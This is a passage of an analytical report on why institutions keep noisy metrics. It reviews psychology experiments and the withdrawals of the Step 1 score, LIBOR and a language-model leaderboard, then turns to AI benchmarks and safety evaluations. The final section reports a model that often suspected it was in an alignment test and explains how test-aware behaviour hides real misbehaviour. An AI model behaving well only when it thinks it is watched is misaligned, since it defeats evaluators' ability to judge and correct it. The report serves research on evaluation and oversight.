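The sunk-cost explanation combines two causes that experimenters have studied separately. One is responsibility for the original decision. In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked participants to imagine they were a company's financial chief and give $10 million to one of two product lines. Five years later in the scenario, they had another $20 million to divide as they liked. Some learned that the product they had chosen was losing money while the other had become profitable. Others read instead that someone else had made the first choice. People gave the failing product far more when they had chosen it themselves, a pattern called escalation of commitment.

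The first $10 million had already been spent in every version, so the amount spent cannot explain the difference. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) examines the effect of spending itself. In a field study, theatergoers who had paid more for a season subscription attended more plays over the next six months. They had all chosen to subscribe, but at different prices. Arkes and Blumer attribute the effect to a wish not to appear wasteful.

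The distinction matters when a firm gets a new chief executive, who did not choose the old metric but may still not want to waste the money spent on it. People do seem to care about wasting what others have invested. In an experiment by Olivola (2018), participants were more likely to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

A meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues (2012) linked both causes to escalation. Another, by Roth, Robbert and Straus (2015), distinguished decisions about using something already paid for, such as a theater ticket, from decisions about investing more, as in Staw's experiment. An institution may face both kinds, since it can keep using a scoring system it has already built or pay for a new version. But meta-analyses rely heavily on published studies, and journals have tended to favor positive results, so later replications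 deserve considerable weight.

Staw's result has not replicated well. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated his experiment in Polish with 365 people, about 50 percent more than he had. Participants gave more to whichever product was doing better, and whether they had made the first choice themselves made no detectable difference. Those who did badly on tests of arithmetic or reflective thinking were no more likely to escalate.

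This is good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one. Staw's theory predicts that responsibility raises spending on a failing product more than on a successful one. With four groups of about 90 people each, the estimate of that difference has a standard error of √(4/90), or about 0.2 standard deviations, so the experiment would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations.

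Staw had also asked the responsible participants to write a short justification of their first choice. Białek and colleagues left this out because writing a justification might also improve people's memory of the product. But executives who adopt a metric usually have to justify it to someone, so Staw's version may be closer to what happens in a firm.

Other attempts, including Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), got mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which used a preregistered analysis, reports partial support for Staw. Earlier studies found the effect in simulated management decisions but not in a marketing task, and among German participants but not Chinese ones.

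The effect of money spent has replicated somewhat better. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell replicated it in 2021. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* reproduced two of three studies from a 1996 paper by Arkes, and in one of the two, participants rated avoiding waste as their most important reason. Effort may work differently from money. Otto (2010) tried three times to reproduce the effect of invested effort reported in *Sunk‐Cost Effects on Purely Behavioral Investments* and failed each time.

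More fundamentally, people may not act as they do in questionnaires. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020) gave the same participants hypothetical scenarios and a task with actual choices. Participants showed the usual sunk-cost effect in the scenarios but the reverse in the task, where past spending made them less willing to continue.

A few studies of escalation have used participants other than students. In a working organization, Dunegan tested two standard pieces of advice for reducing escalation. He found conditional support for having someone other than the first decision-maker make later decisions, but reducing the risk of project failure did not reduce escalation. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that past mistakes affect later escalation, and that managers who have persisted with a failing project respond differently from those who have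 abandoned a promising one too early. So an executive's reaction to a bad audit may depend partly on which of these mistakes he made last time.

Having someone else review a metric is still reasonable, because it costs little and may help. But the best-known experiment on responsibility replicates only in part, so it doesn't justify assuming that sunk cost is the main reason any particular firm keeps a metric.

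### Bad news about one's own ability

Experiments on identity usually give people honest but imperfect feedback about themselves. In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) ranked participants within groups of ten by intelligence and by attractiveness. Participants estimated their own rank and then learned several times whether they ranked above or below another member of their group, chosen at random.

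Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much they should have changed their minds. Someone who thinks all ten ranks are equally likely has a 50 percent chance of being in the top half. The chance that another member, chosen at random, ranks higher is 0 for the person ranked first, 1/9 for the second, 2/9 for the third, and so on up to 9/9 for the tenth. These chances add up to 45/9 for all ten ranks and 10/9 for the top five. The chance of being in the top half should therefore fall to 10/45, or 22 percent, after one unfavorable comparison, and rise to 78 percent after one favorable comparison.

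Participants revised their beliefs fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news. After bad news, their revisions were erratic and took too little account of the strength of the evidence, and the participants were less keen to learn more. Neither pattern appeared in a control task unrelated to the participants' own qualities.

In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020), participants took an intelligence test and learned how they compared with a few others. Right afterward, both good and bad news changed their beliefs about their rank. A month later, the effect of good news remained, but the effect of bad news had largely faded, and participants remembered the bad news less well. Paying them for accuracy reduced these differences.

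Coutts (2019), in *Good News and Bad News Are Still News*, did not find this asymmetry. He compared feedback about ability with feedback on neutral subjects and saw the same departures from Bayes' rule in both. He warns against attributing such errors to self-regard.

Zimmermann's result fits Kahneman's impression that the firm accepted his findings and then ignored them. Even if everyone in the meeting accepts an audit's findings, they may need repeating before the next bonus round, preferably to people with a financial reason to get them right.

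However, a reliability study, unlike a bad test result, is good news for someone at the bottom of the ranking, because it shows that their low score was mostly bad luck. It is unwelcome to someone at the top. If identity keeps a metric in place, the top scorers should be the ones who forget the study. Neither Eil and Rao nor Zimmermann tested how people react when they learn that their feedback was noise.

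### Groups that stay with a bad norm

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) reports the most informative experiment on the coordination explanation. The researchers put 1,020 students into 54 groups, mostly of 20 people. In each round, students met a random partner and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. Then, one by one and at random, students began to earn more from green, until the whole group would have gained by switching. But anyone whose choice differed from their partner's paid a penalty that grew with the number of people in the group choosing the other color, so whoever switched first paid the most.

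In their model, each person switches once a large enough share of the group has done so. That share is

personal threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × b / p

where b is the gain from one's preferred color, p is the largest possible penalty, and γ is the number of rounds by which a person expects their own switch to speed up the group's change. A group tips when even people with a γ of zero, who expect to have no influence, find it worthwhile to follow.

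In the baseline groups this tipping threshold was 43 percent, so b / p was 0.14. A person goes first only if their own threshold is zero or less, which required a γ of at least about 6.1 in these groups. When the researchers increased the gain from change until b / p reached 0.40, the tipping threshold fell to 30 percent and a γ of 1.5 was enough. Andreoni and colleagues estimate that γ has a mean of 1.73 and a standard deviation of 1.91. If γ is normally distributed, as they assume, about 1 percent of people would go first in the baseline and about 55 percent with the larger gain.

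The results followed the same pattern.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger gain from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| A reward for early switchers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
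| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

Each condition had six groups. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the poll and the baseline less than 1 percent of the time. For the conditions in which three groups switched, chance would produce as large a gap from the baseline about 9 percent of the time, so the evidence for those conditions is only suggestive. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, by the same researchers, reports that ten of the twelve groups in the poll and public information conditions switched, one more than in the working paper.

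The poll result is the most useful one for institutions because the poll left the gains and penalties unchanged. Students already knew how preferences would shift over time, but voting made it much clearer that the rest of the group also wanted green now and expected others to choose it. Faster feedback may have had the opposite effect, because it quickly showed would-be leaders that nobody was following.

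Groups did badly when members could set the penalty themselves. According to VoxEU, members who still preferred blue chose high penalties first, and those who preferred green then did the same to avoid the cost of a messy transition. People who had just lost money through a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. Something similar may happen in machine learning, where researchers who want to abandon a benchmark may still reject papers that omit it when they act as reviewers.

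Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2019), in *'Everybody's doing it'*, tested whether bad norms survive even when people know what others want. They found clear evidence that uncertainty about others' preferences is crucial to a bad norm's survival, and that stronger social interactions also help it last. In the other experiment, the baseline groups stayed with blue although they knew the odds that preferences would change. This need not conflict with the 2019 finding, because those students didn't know what the members of their own group currently preferred. Both experiments suggest that telling people what the others want is worthwhile.

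*Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment that put a delay between people's support for a change and the change itself. Both the delay and a higher number of required supporters discouraged groups from abandoning a norm they disliked. Letting members talk helped them choose a better norm in the present, but not necessarily when it was uncertain whether a future change would happen. An industry that wants to retire a metric in two years would therefore do better with a binding date than with a statement of intent.

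### How many have to go first

If a poll is not possible, a determined minority may be able to start the change. In *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two members saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name, even when it lost them money.

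At the end, 6 percent of the other members were using the new name in the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, compared with 72 to 100 percent in the five groups where they made up 25 percent or more. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

A simple model explains why the change is so abrupt. Suppose people remember their last 12 partners and use whichever name most of them used. If 15 percent of the group are confederates using the new name and everyone else uses the old one, the chance that at least seven of a person's last 12 partners used the new name is about 0.07 percent. With 25 percent confederates, it is about 1.4 percent, or 20 times as high. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. With memories of about this length, the model predicted 80 percent of participants' choices.

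Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 percent figure is not universal. People with shorter memories are easier to convert, and people attached to the old convention are slightly harder. Earlier estimates of the critical share ranged from 10 to 40 percent, and *Vanishing size of critical mass for tipping points in social convention* (2021) argues that much smaller groups may be enough.

 

In an industry of ten AI labs, 25 percent would mean three labs. But the confederates worked for the researchers and had nothing to lose, unlike a lab that leads a change. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, most of the students who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. These students tended to tolerate risk and dislike conforming.

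Labs also have advantages that the participants lacked. The participants were anonymous and met at random, and Centola's did not even know how large their group was. A handful of labs can identify each other and publish their intentions, so a public commitment from a few of them should be more effective than one from the same share of strangers. The stakes are far higher for labs, but in the model a group's tipping threshold depends on the ratio of gain to penalty, so increasing both by the same factor would not change it. Higher stakes might still make people more cautious about going first.

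### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed people that the score determining their pay was mostly luck and then let them replace it. Brownback and Kuhn's principals knew about luck but had no metric to vote on. Andreoni's students could abandon a norm, but the norm was a choice of color, and nobody's reputation depended on it.

An experiment could fill this gap by having groups of eight people solve puzzles for ten rounds. Each person's score would be the number of puzzles solved plus random noise large enough to lower the score's reliability to about 0.10. The top two scorers in each round would earn a bonus and a place on a public list. The researchers would then show the group how weakly the rankings correlated from round to round, as Kahneman did, and offer a more reliable score. Members would vote in secret on whether to switch, and vote again a month later in case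 the evidence had faded from memory.

In an experiment where luck decided most of the rankings, high and low scorers would be nearly equal in ability and would have about the same to gain from a better metric. If high scorers still defended the old metric, financial interest could hardly be the reason. Company records cannot separate financial interest from other explanations as cleanly. Different versions of the experiment could test each explanation.

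| Explanation | What the researchers would vary | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether they describe the puzzles as an intelligence test or a game | High scorers defend the metric more when it is an intelligence test |
| Sunk cost: responsibility | Whether the group or a computer chose the metric | Groups that chose it keep it more often |
| Sunk cost: money spent | Whether the group paid a fee for the metric | Groups that paid keep it more often |
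| Coordination | Whether members switch one at a time or all together | Groups keep it mainly when members must switch alone |
| Defensibility | Whether members must justify the bonuses to an outsider who has not seen the audit | Groups that must justify them keep it more often |
| Metric still worth having | Whether the new score costs more to produce | Groups keep the old one mainly when the new one costs more |

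The experiment would have to be large, because each group produces only one decision. If half the groups in one version kept the metric and 30 percent did in another, researchers would need about 90 groups in each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Each version would then need 720 people, which would cost about $26,000 at the average of $36 per person that Andreoni and colleagues paid.

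A company could run a more realistic test on its own bonuses. For example, a bank with several hundred branches could show the audit to managers at half of them, chosen at random, and then ask every branch to vote on next year's formula.

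## Metrics that were withdrawn, and what it took

Studying only institutions that kept their metrics cannot show why they kept them, because institutions that dropped theirs may have faced the same conditions. Three withdrawn metrics allow some comparison: a medical licensing score, an interest rate called LIBOR and a leaderboard of AI models.

### The Step 1 score

Step 1, the first part of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, tests whether medical students know enough science to continue toward a license. That decision requires only a pass or a fail, but the exam also produced a three-digit score, which the residency programs that train new graduates as specialists used to choose among applicants. *Red Flags, Geography, Exam Scores, and Other Factors Used by Program Directors* cites a 2018 survey in which 94 percent of program directors considered Step 1 when deciding whom to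 interview, and 64 percent required a minimum score. Directors needed some kind of filter; in emergency medicine, each reviewed an average of 953 applications in 2019–20, according to *Emergency Medicine Program Directors’ Perspectives on Changes to Step 1 Scoring*.

The score had a standard error of 6 points. The Health Care Blog points out that a student who scored 240 could therefore have a true score anywhere from 228 to 252. The gap between two students' scores had a standard error of 6 × √2, or 8.5 points, so a director needed a gap of about 17 points to be fairly sure which of them knew more.

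The scores were still much less noisy than a fund manager's yearly return. Among US seniors who got into their preferred specialty, scores had a standard deviation of 17 points, which gives a reliability of 1 − 6²/17², or 0.88. In a competitive specialty where applicants' scores had a standard deviation of only 10, reliability would be 0.64. Minimum scores made the noise more harmful. If a program interviewed nobody below 230, an applicant with a true score of 236 had about a 16 percent chance of missing the cutoff through bad luck.

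There was also dispute over what the score predicted. *Holistic Review, Mitigating Bias, and Other Strategies in Residency Recruitment*, a guide for residency directors, says that such exams predict results on later exams but not success in residency or the quality of care. It adds that applicants from groups underrepresented in medicine score lower on average, so a cutoff excludes more of them. However, directors had a practical reason to care about later exams, and a metric based on those exams helped keep the score in use. *The Changing Landscape of Pediatric Cardiology Fellowship Applications* notes that low Step 1 scores go with failure on the exams that certify specialists, and that the body overseeing residency programs tracks how many of their graduates pass.

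*A comparison of orthopaedic surgery and internal medicine perceptions* recounts that in 2008 an official committee drew attention to the unintended effects of Step 1 scores. In March 2019 the exam's two owners, the Federation of State Medical Boards and the National Board of Medical Examiners, held a conference on scoring with three other medical organizations. On February 12, 2020, the owners announced that Step 1 would move to pass/fail reporting, and USMLE's *Step 1 pass/fail score reporting implementation date* (2021) later set the date as January 26, 2022. Their stated aim was to "reduce the adverse impact of the current overemphasis on USMLE performance" in choosing residents, and they did not give noise as the reason.

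Program directors disapproved because they were losing a warning of future exam failure and an objective way to compare students from different schools. But the exam's owners could stop reporting the numeric score without the directors' approval. The owners of the equivalent exam for osteopathic students, who train in a separate branch of American medicine, made the same change on May 10, 2022 (*The Early Impact of Deciding to Take the United States Medical Licensing*).

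A pass/fail result still contains noise, but the noise matters only to students near the pass mark. That mark rose from 194 to 196 on the day Step 1 switched to pass/fail, according to USMLE's *Change to Step 1 Passing Standard begins January 26, 2022* (2021). A student with a true score of 208 would fail about 2 percent of the time. Chance differences between higher scores, such as 235 and 245, no longer affect anyone's application.

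### What residency programs used instead

Many directors turned to Step 2 Clinical Knowledge (Step 2 CK), a later exam in the same series that still has a three-digit score. USMLE puts its standard error at about 5 points, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two applicants could be measurement error. If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of about 15, the reliability is 0.89, almost the same as before. These directors therefore replaced one fairly precise exam score with another, and it is unclear whether the new one better predicts who will be a good doctor.

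*Analyzing Predictors of Interviews Across Surgical and Nonsurgical Specialties* examined applications from 2018 to 2024 using the Texas STAR database. Step 2 CK scores predicted interviews in every specialty, but the strongest predictor in most was honors in clerkships, the hospital rotations in the later years of medical school. Because Step 2 CK predicted interviews throughout, this result alone does not show how much weight moved to it after 2022.

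In dermatology, *Mentorship in a changing dermatology landscape* describes a shift toward Step 2 CK, research and clerkship grades, along with letters, personal statements and other subjective material. These could easily be noisier than Step 1. Different supervisors grade different students, much as different underwriters priced the insurance cases in Kahneman's example. The shift came partly from the change to Step 1 and partly because many medical schools had stopped grading courses and ranking students at about the same time.

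The old score also remained in use after it was withdrawn. Students who took Step 1 by January 25, 2022 kept the number on their transcripts (USMLE, 2021), so directors began to see applicants with and without scores in the same year. *Tipping the Scales*, a study of applications to plastic surgery programs, found that programs significantly changed their priorities when they had no numeric score. But among 2023–24 applicants who still had a score, it continued to predict who got a place.

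An earlier analysis that the study cites found that in 2020–21, each extra point on Step 1 was associated with 7 percent higher odds of a place in plastic surgery. If programs were reacting to the score itself, scoring 6 points higher by luck multiplied an applicant's odds by 1.07⁶, or about 1.5, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 60 percent.

### The end of LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a shared reference number used to set payments on loans, bonds and derivatives. It was not an incentive metric, and its main fault was not noise, so its history bears only on the coordination explanation.

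Every working day, each bank on the LIBOR panel estimated the interest rate it would pay to borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest to set LIBOR. With 16 banks, that left eight estimates. If one of those eight banks raised its estimate by 0.04 percentage points and stayed among the eight, LIBOR rose by 0.005 points. Over three months, that increase was worth $125,000 to a trader receiving LIBOR on $10 billion.

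Journalists were questioning banks' LIBOR estimates by 2008, and in June 2012 US and British authorities fined Barclays about $450 million for attempted manipulation. The estimates also rested on few transactions. In a July 2017 speech, Andrew Bailey, then head of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said that the dozen or so banks contributing daily to one LIBOR rate had made only 15 relevant transactions between them in all of 2016.

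Contracts made it hard for any one party to stop using LIBOR on its own. A company with a LIBOR loan often held a LIBOR derivative to protect itself against rising rates, and changing only one of them would have left the payments mismatched. Changing a contract required the other party's consent, and many US bonds required the consent of every holder. Most older contracts had fallback clauses, which set out what to do if LIBOR was unavailable, but lawyers had written them for short interruptions. Under some of these clauses, the last published rate would have stayed in force, turning a floating-rate bond into a fixed-rate one until it matured.

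Choosing a replacement did not reduce the use of LIBOR. In June 2017 a committee convened by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, chose the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), which is based on actual overnight loans backed by US government debt. A month later, Bailey announced that his agency would stop compelling banks to contribute to LIBOR after 2021. Yet by the committee's estimates, dollar contracts tied to LIBOR grew from about $200 trillion at the end of 2016 to $223 trillion at the end of 2020.

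Regulators and the derivatives industry then worked to move contracts off LIBOR. In October 2020 the industry's trade association published a standard fallback clause. By signing once, a firm added the clause to its existing derivatives with every other firm that signed. Otherwise, a thousand firms that all trade with each other would need 499,500 separate agreements. US bank regulators told banks to stop writing new LIBOR contracts by the end of 2021. In March 2021 the Financial Conduct Authority set the end of 2021 as the final date for most LIBOR rates and June 30, 2023 for the main dollar ones.

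The clause also kept the change from enriching one side at the other's expense. SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because it is based on secured loans, so switching without an adjustment would have cut lenders' income. The clause added to SOFR the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years, which was 0.26161 percentage points for three-month dollar LIBOR. On a $100 million loan, that preserved about $262,000 a year in interest for the lender.

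Congress passed the Adjustable Interest Rate (LIBOR) Act in March 2022 for contracts that still had no workable fallback. The act replaced LIBOR with a rate based on SOFR after June 2023 and protected parties from lawsuits over using it. A temporary version of dollar LIBOR, calculated from SOFR for the remaining contracts, ended in September 2024, 12 years after the Barclays fine.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

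Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for anyone to download, launched its Open LLM Leaderboard in 2023. It ran every model through the same tests under the same setup, so developers could not use a special setup to raise their own models' scores. More than 2 million people visited in ten months. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard* quotes a complaint that the leaderboard led people to build models that are "useless for real usage," though the article defends it as a tool for researchers.

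The ranking also could not reliably separate adjacent models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) tested the gap between each of 395 models from the first version and the one ranked just below it. Of the 394 gaps, 391 were not statistically significant, and the typical gap was about a sixth of its standard error. Small gaps were inevitable with so many models in the ranking.

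Part of the noise came from the leaderboard's equal weighting of tests of very different sizes, which tended to make the shorter tests add the most noise. Yang and Chen give the example of a mathematics test with 1,319 questions and a general knowledge test with 14,042. The mathematics test had under 9 percent of their combined questions but contributed about 91 percent of the noise variance in their average.

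*Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* gives other reasons for Hugging Face's revision of the leaderboard in June 2024. Models had reached human scores on several tests, some models had apparently been trained on the questions, and some tests contained errors. Fixing these problems had taken a while, partly because the maintainers had other work. When a user, TNTOutburst, asked for news in *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, the maintainers answered that they had put discussions of contamination on hold while they finished some evaluation software.

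The new version replaced all six tests and changed how it combined their scores. Suppose model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a test with two choices per question, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. But guessing earns 50 on the second test, so the new version counted only points above 50, as a percentage of the 50 points available. A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, which gives B the higher average, 5 to 2.

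Hugging Face compared the old and new scores in words and charts. Scores on the new knowledge tests were "reasonably correlated" with scores on the old one. Scores on the old and new mathematics tests mostly agreed, but some models that had scored 0 on the old test because it cut off their answers did well on the new one, and some with high old scores fell almost to 0. Five leading models kept fairly stable ranks. These comparisons covered mostly prominent models that the staff and community had picked to be tested first.

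The revised leaderboard still contained errors. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reported that February that the new mathematics test marked many correct answers wrong because they were not in the expected format. The test was therefore biased against certain styles of answer. After the company rescored all 3,751 models, they gained an average of 61 correct answers out of 1,324, and DeepSeek's models almost tripled their scores. The top four places overall did not change, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

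The leaderboard closed a month later. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) reports that it stopped accepting models on March 13, 2025, with 4,576 on the list. Its creators said its six tests did not measure the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer models, and this time they offered no direct replacement. The next day, the user burtenshaw recommended several other leaderboards on Hugging Face's site, starting with the Chatbot Arena. Identical copies of one model later turned out to score 17 points apart there. One developer replied angrily to the recommendations that small developers now had nowhere to compete, and that his own model had been the best of its type.

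Researchers still use the old results. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) included the leaderboard in its analysis because it had been so influential, even though updates had stopped. This doesn't count as keeping the metric as an incentive, since nobody can now gain a rank by submitting a model.

### What the withdrawals had in common

| | Step 1 score | LIBOR | Open LLM Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
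| Who had authority | The exam's two owners | British and US regulators, and Congress for some contracts | Hugging Face |
| Replacement | None official, but Step 2 CK scores already existed | SOFR | Six new tests in 2024, none in 2025 |
| Date that bound everyone | January 26, 2022, for new test takers | End of 2021 or June 2023, with temporary rates for old contracts | March 13, 2025, for submissions |
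| People invested in the old number | Kept their scores | Got a fixed adjustment to their payments | Could consult archived results, but needed a new test to enter the 2024 ranking |

In each case, someone had the power to stop the metric from being produced. OpenAI lacked that power when it disowned SWE-bench Verified, because other companies could keep running the benchmark and quoting their scores. But having the power is not enough, since Congress could have abolished MIPS at any time after its advisers recommended doing so in 2018 and didn't.

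LIBOR fits the coordination explanation best. Under that explanation, nearly everyone should switch on a common date, and LIBOR's users did so once regulators had fixed the date and the contracts allowed it. The earlier announcement had not stopped LIBOR contracts from growing. It is hard to say how much of the delay came from waiting for others and how much from contracts that nobody had the legal power to change.

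Medical students had a similar problem. A student who spent less time on Step 1 could lose interviews to those who spent more, even if all of them would have preferred to study something else. The change freed them all from that competition at once, though some of it has probably moved to Step 2 CK. Program directors, by contrast, could each have ignored Step 1 without waiting for the others. The defensibility explanation predicts their move to another exam score, but a director who only wanted a quick and fairly useful filter would have done the same. A survey could distinguish between these explanations by asking directors whether they would give up exam scores if someone else read the applications for them.

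These cases offer less support for the other explanations. The organizations that had invested the most in Step 1 and the leaderboard ended them, which counts against sunk cost as an obstacle for those owners. The angry developer may have been defending his view of himself as skilled, but he had also lost a place to advertise his work. Protecting existing scores may have made the Step 1 change easier to accept, but it also let plastic surgery programs keep using those scores.

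These three cases were chosen because they ended in withdrawal, so they can suggest causes but not establish them. The sample excludes any owner too attached to its metric to give it up, so sunk cost and identity may matter more than they appear to here. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one difference. A better test would compare many metrics that faced similar criticism, including those that survived, and check whether a common date or protection for existing users made withdrawal more likely.

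## Revising capability and safety metrics at AI labs and evaluators

AI labs cannot wait for that comparison because they have to replace their metrics every year or so. How hard a metric is to revise depends partly on who gains from a high score. There is fairly good public evidence on this for companies, but almost none for individual employees.

### What people gain from a high score

In July 2025 Business Insider reported on contractor projects meant to raise the rank of xAI's model Grok 3 on a coding leaderboard. According to AI CERTs' summary of the report, a platform run by Scale AI allegedly supplied prompts resembling the tasks on WebDev Arena, where visitors compare websites made by two models. The leaderboard's chief executive replied that collecting data through contractors is a normal part of developing a model. If the report is right, xAI paid people to work on a rank, though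 this is weaker evidence than a contract that pays more for a higher rank. Such data also biases the score, since it helps the model every time someone tries a similar task.

Meta provides the clearest public sign that benchmark results affect careers. Yann LeCun, who was leaving as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the published results for Llama 4 "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg then lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI organization, and many people left. But LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in the company's language models since the first Llama, and he was leaving after disagreements over the company's direction. The career effect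 he describes was also a punishment for misleading scores, not a reward for high ones.

A lab can raise its reported scores by picking the highest-scoring model for each benchmark, even when the models are equally good. The highest score among three equally good models is on average about 0.85 standard errors above their true score. On a 500-question benchmark with a standard error of 1.8 points, that adds about 1.5 points. If a lab did this on five benchmarks, no single model could be expected to match all five reported scores.

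Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, list prestige, citations, downloads and institutional influence among the rewards for a record score. Their paper is a philosophical argument about injustice and does not measure effects on careers. They also describe how OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organizations kept the funding secret until the release, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems.

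Some companies that run AI leaderboards now earn revenue from AI labs. The Next Web (2026) reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December, from selling evaluations to AI labs and other businesses. Roof and Drew report that its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft. Arena also ranks these companies' models. Sacra's *Design Arena*, an investment research profile, estimates that a second leaderboard company reached annualized revenue of $60 million in July, mostly from a few leading labs.

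*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites the rating agency Moody's as an example of the credible oversight that AI evaluation lacks. The example is awkward because companies pay Moody's to rate their own bonds, much as labs pay Arena. This is not evidence that a leaderboard company has changed a rank to please a customer, and one caught doing so could lose its whole business. But leaderboard companies would also lose income if labs stopped caring about ranks, so they have a reason to keep publishing a ranking after it stops distinguishing the top models.

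Evidence about pay and promotion inside AI labs is missing. Ma and colleagues could study mutual fund bonuses because US regulators require funds to describe them. AI labs don't have to do this for their researchers and engineers, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study. Some teams quite plausibly earn bonuses for benchmark gains, but no public evidence shows how many do or how large the bonuses are. Researchers could survey staff at several labs about whether scores appear in their bonus formulas, performance reviews and promotion cases.

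### When the score is a safety measure

Some of the same benchmarks help labs decide whether a model is safe to release. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide which safeguards a model needs as its dangerous abilities grow. In its audit of SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI wrote that coding evaluations inform decisions under the framework and that flawed ones can misrepresent the case for a model's safety. In 2024, OpenAI had already said that it had to examine the evaluations themselves to avoid underestimating or overestimating risk.

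A customer choosing a coding model should worry more about scores that are too high, while someone deciding whether a model needs safeguards should worry more about scores that are too low. Most of the faults that engineers found in Pro made scores too low, because the tests rejected correct code. Suppose a lab had promised extra safeguards at a score of 80 percent. A model that wrote correct code for every task, without having memorized any answers, could have stayed near 75 percent and never triggered them.

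How biased a metric is can also depend on what it is used for. METR (2025) gave AI agents 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and found that their code often worked but was not usable as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. Such tests therefore overstate how much a software project gains from a model, but they may not overstate the danger, since someone writing malicious software has little reason to care about formatting.

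METR's best-known metric, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In November 2025 METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If a lab had promised to tighten security once a model's time horizon reached 8 hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model had reached that threshold.

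Much of that range was noise from having few long tasks. In January 2026 METR published a revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number longer than eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimate for the same model rose to about 5 hours 20 minutes, and the range narrowed to roughly 3 to 12 hours, which still includes 8 hours. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the range further but would not remove a bias, such as tests passing code that a maintainer would send back.

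Anthropic's safety policy calls for action if AI is substantially accelerating AI research, whether the company has observed the speed-up or only expects it. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met this threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Five days earlier, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

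A rate of progress is harder to measure than a level because it depends on at least two noisy measurements. Suppose the best model's time horizon doubles twice in a year, from 4 to 16 hours, but each figure could be off by a factor of 1.5. The true growth could easily be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.8 doublings. A lab that waited for a clear measurement might therefore cross the threshold a year before it knew. Acting on expectations avoids that delay but replaces measurement noise with noise in human judgment, since another group of forecasters might have expected something else. Averaging several people's independent forecasts would reduce the noise in judgment.

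METR also reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. One understatement could be bad luck, but several in a row would be strong evidence that the company's reports are biased. Outsiders will have trouble checking because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

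Behavioral tests can also mislead because a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves half the time. If it suspects 96 percent of the tests, testers will record misbehavior in 2 percent of them, although the rate in real use could be 50 percent. Running more of the same tests would make the 2 percent estimate more precise but no closer to the rate in real use.

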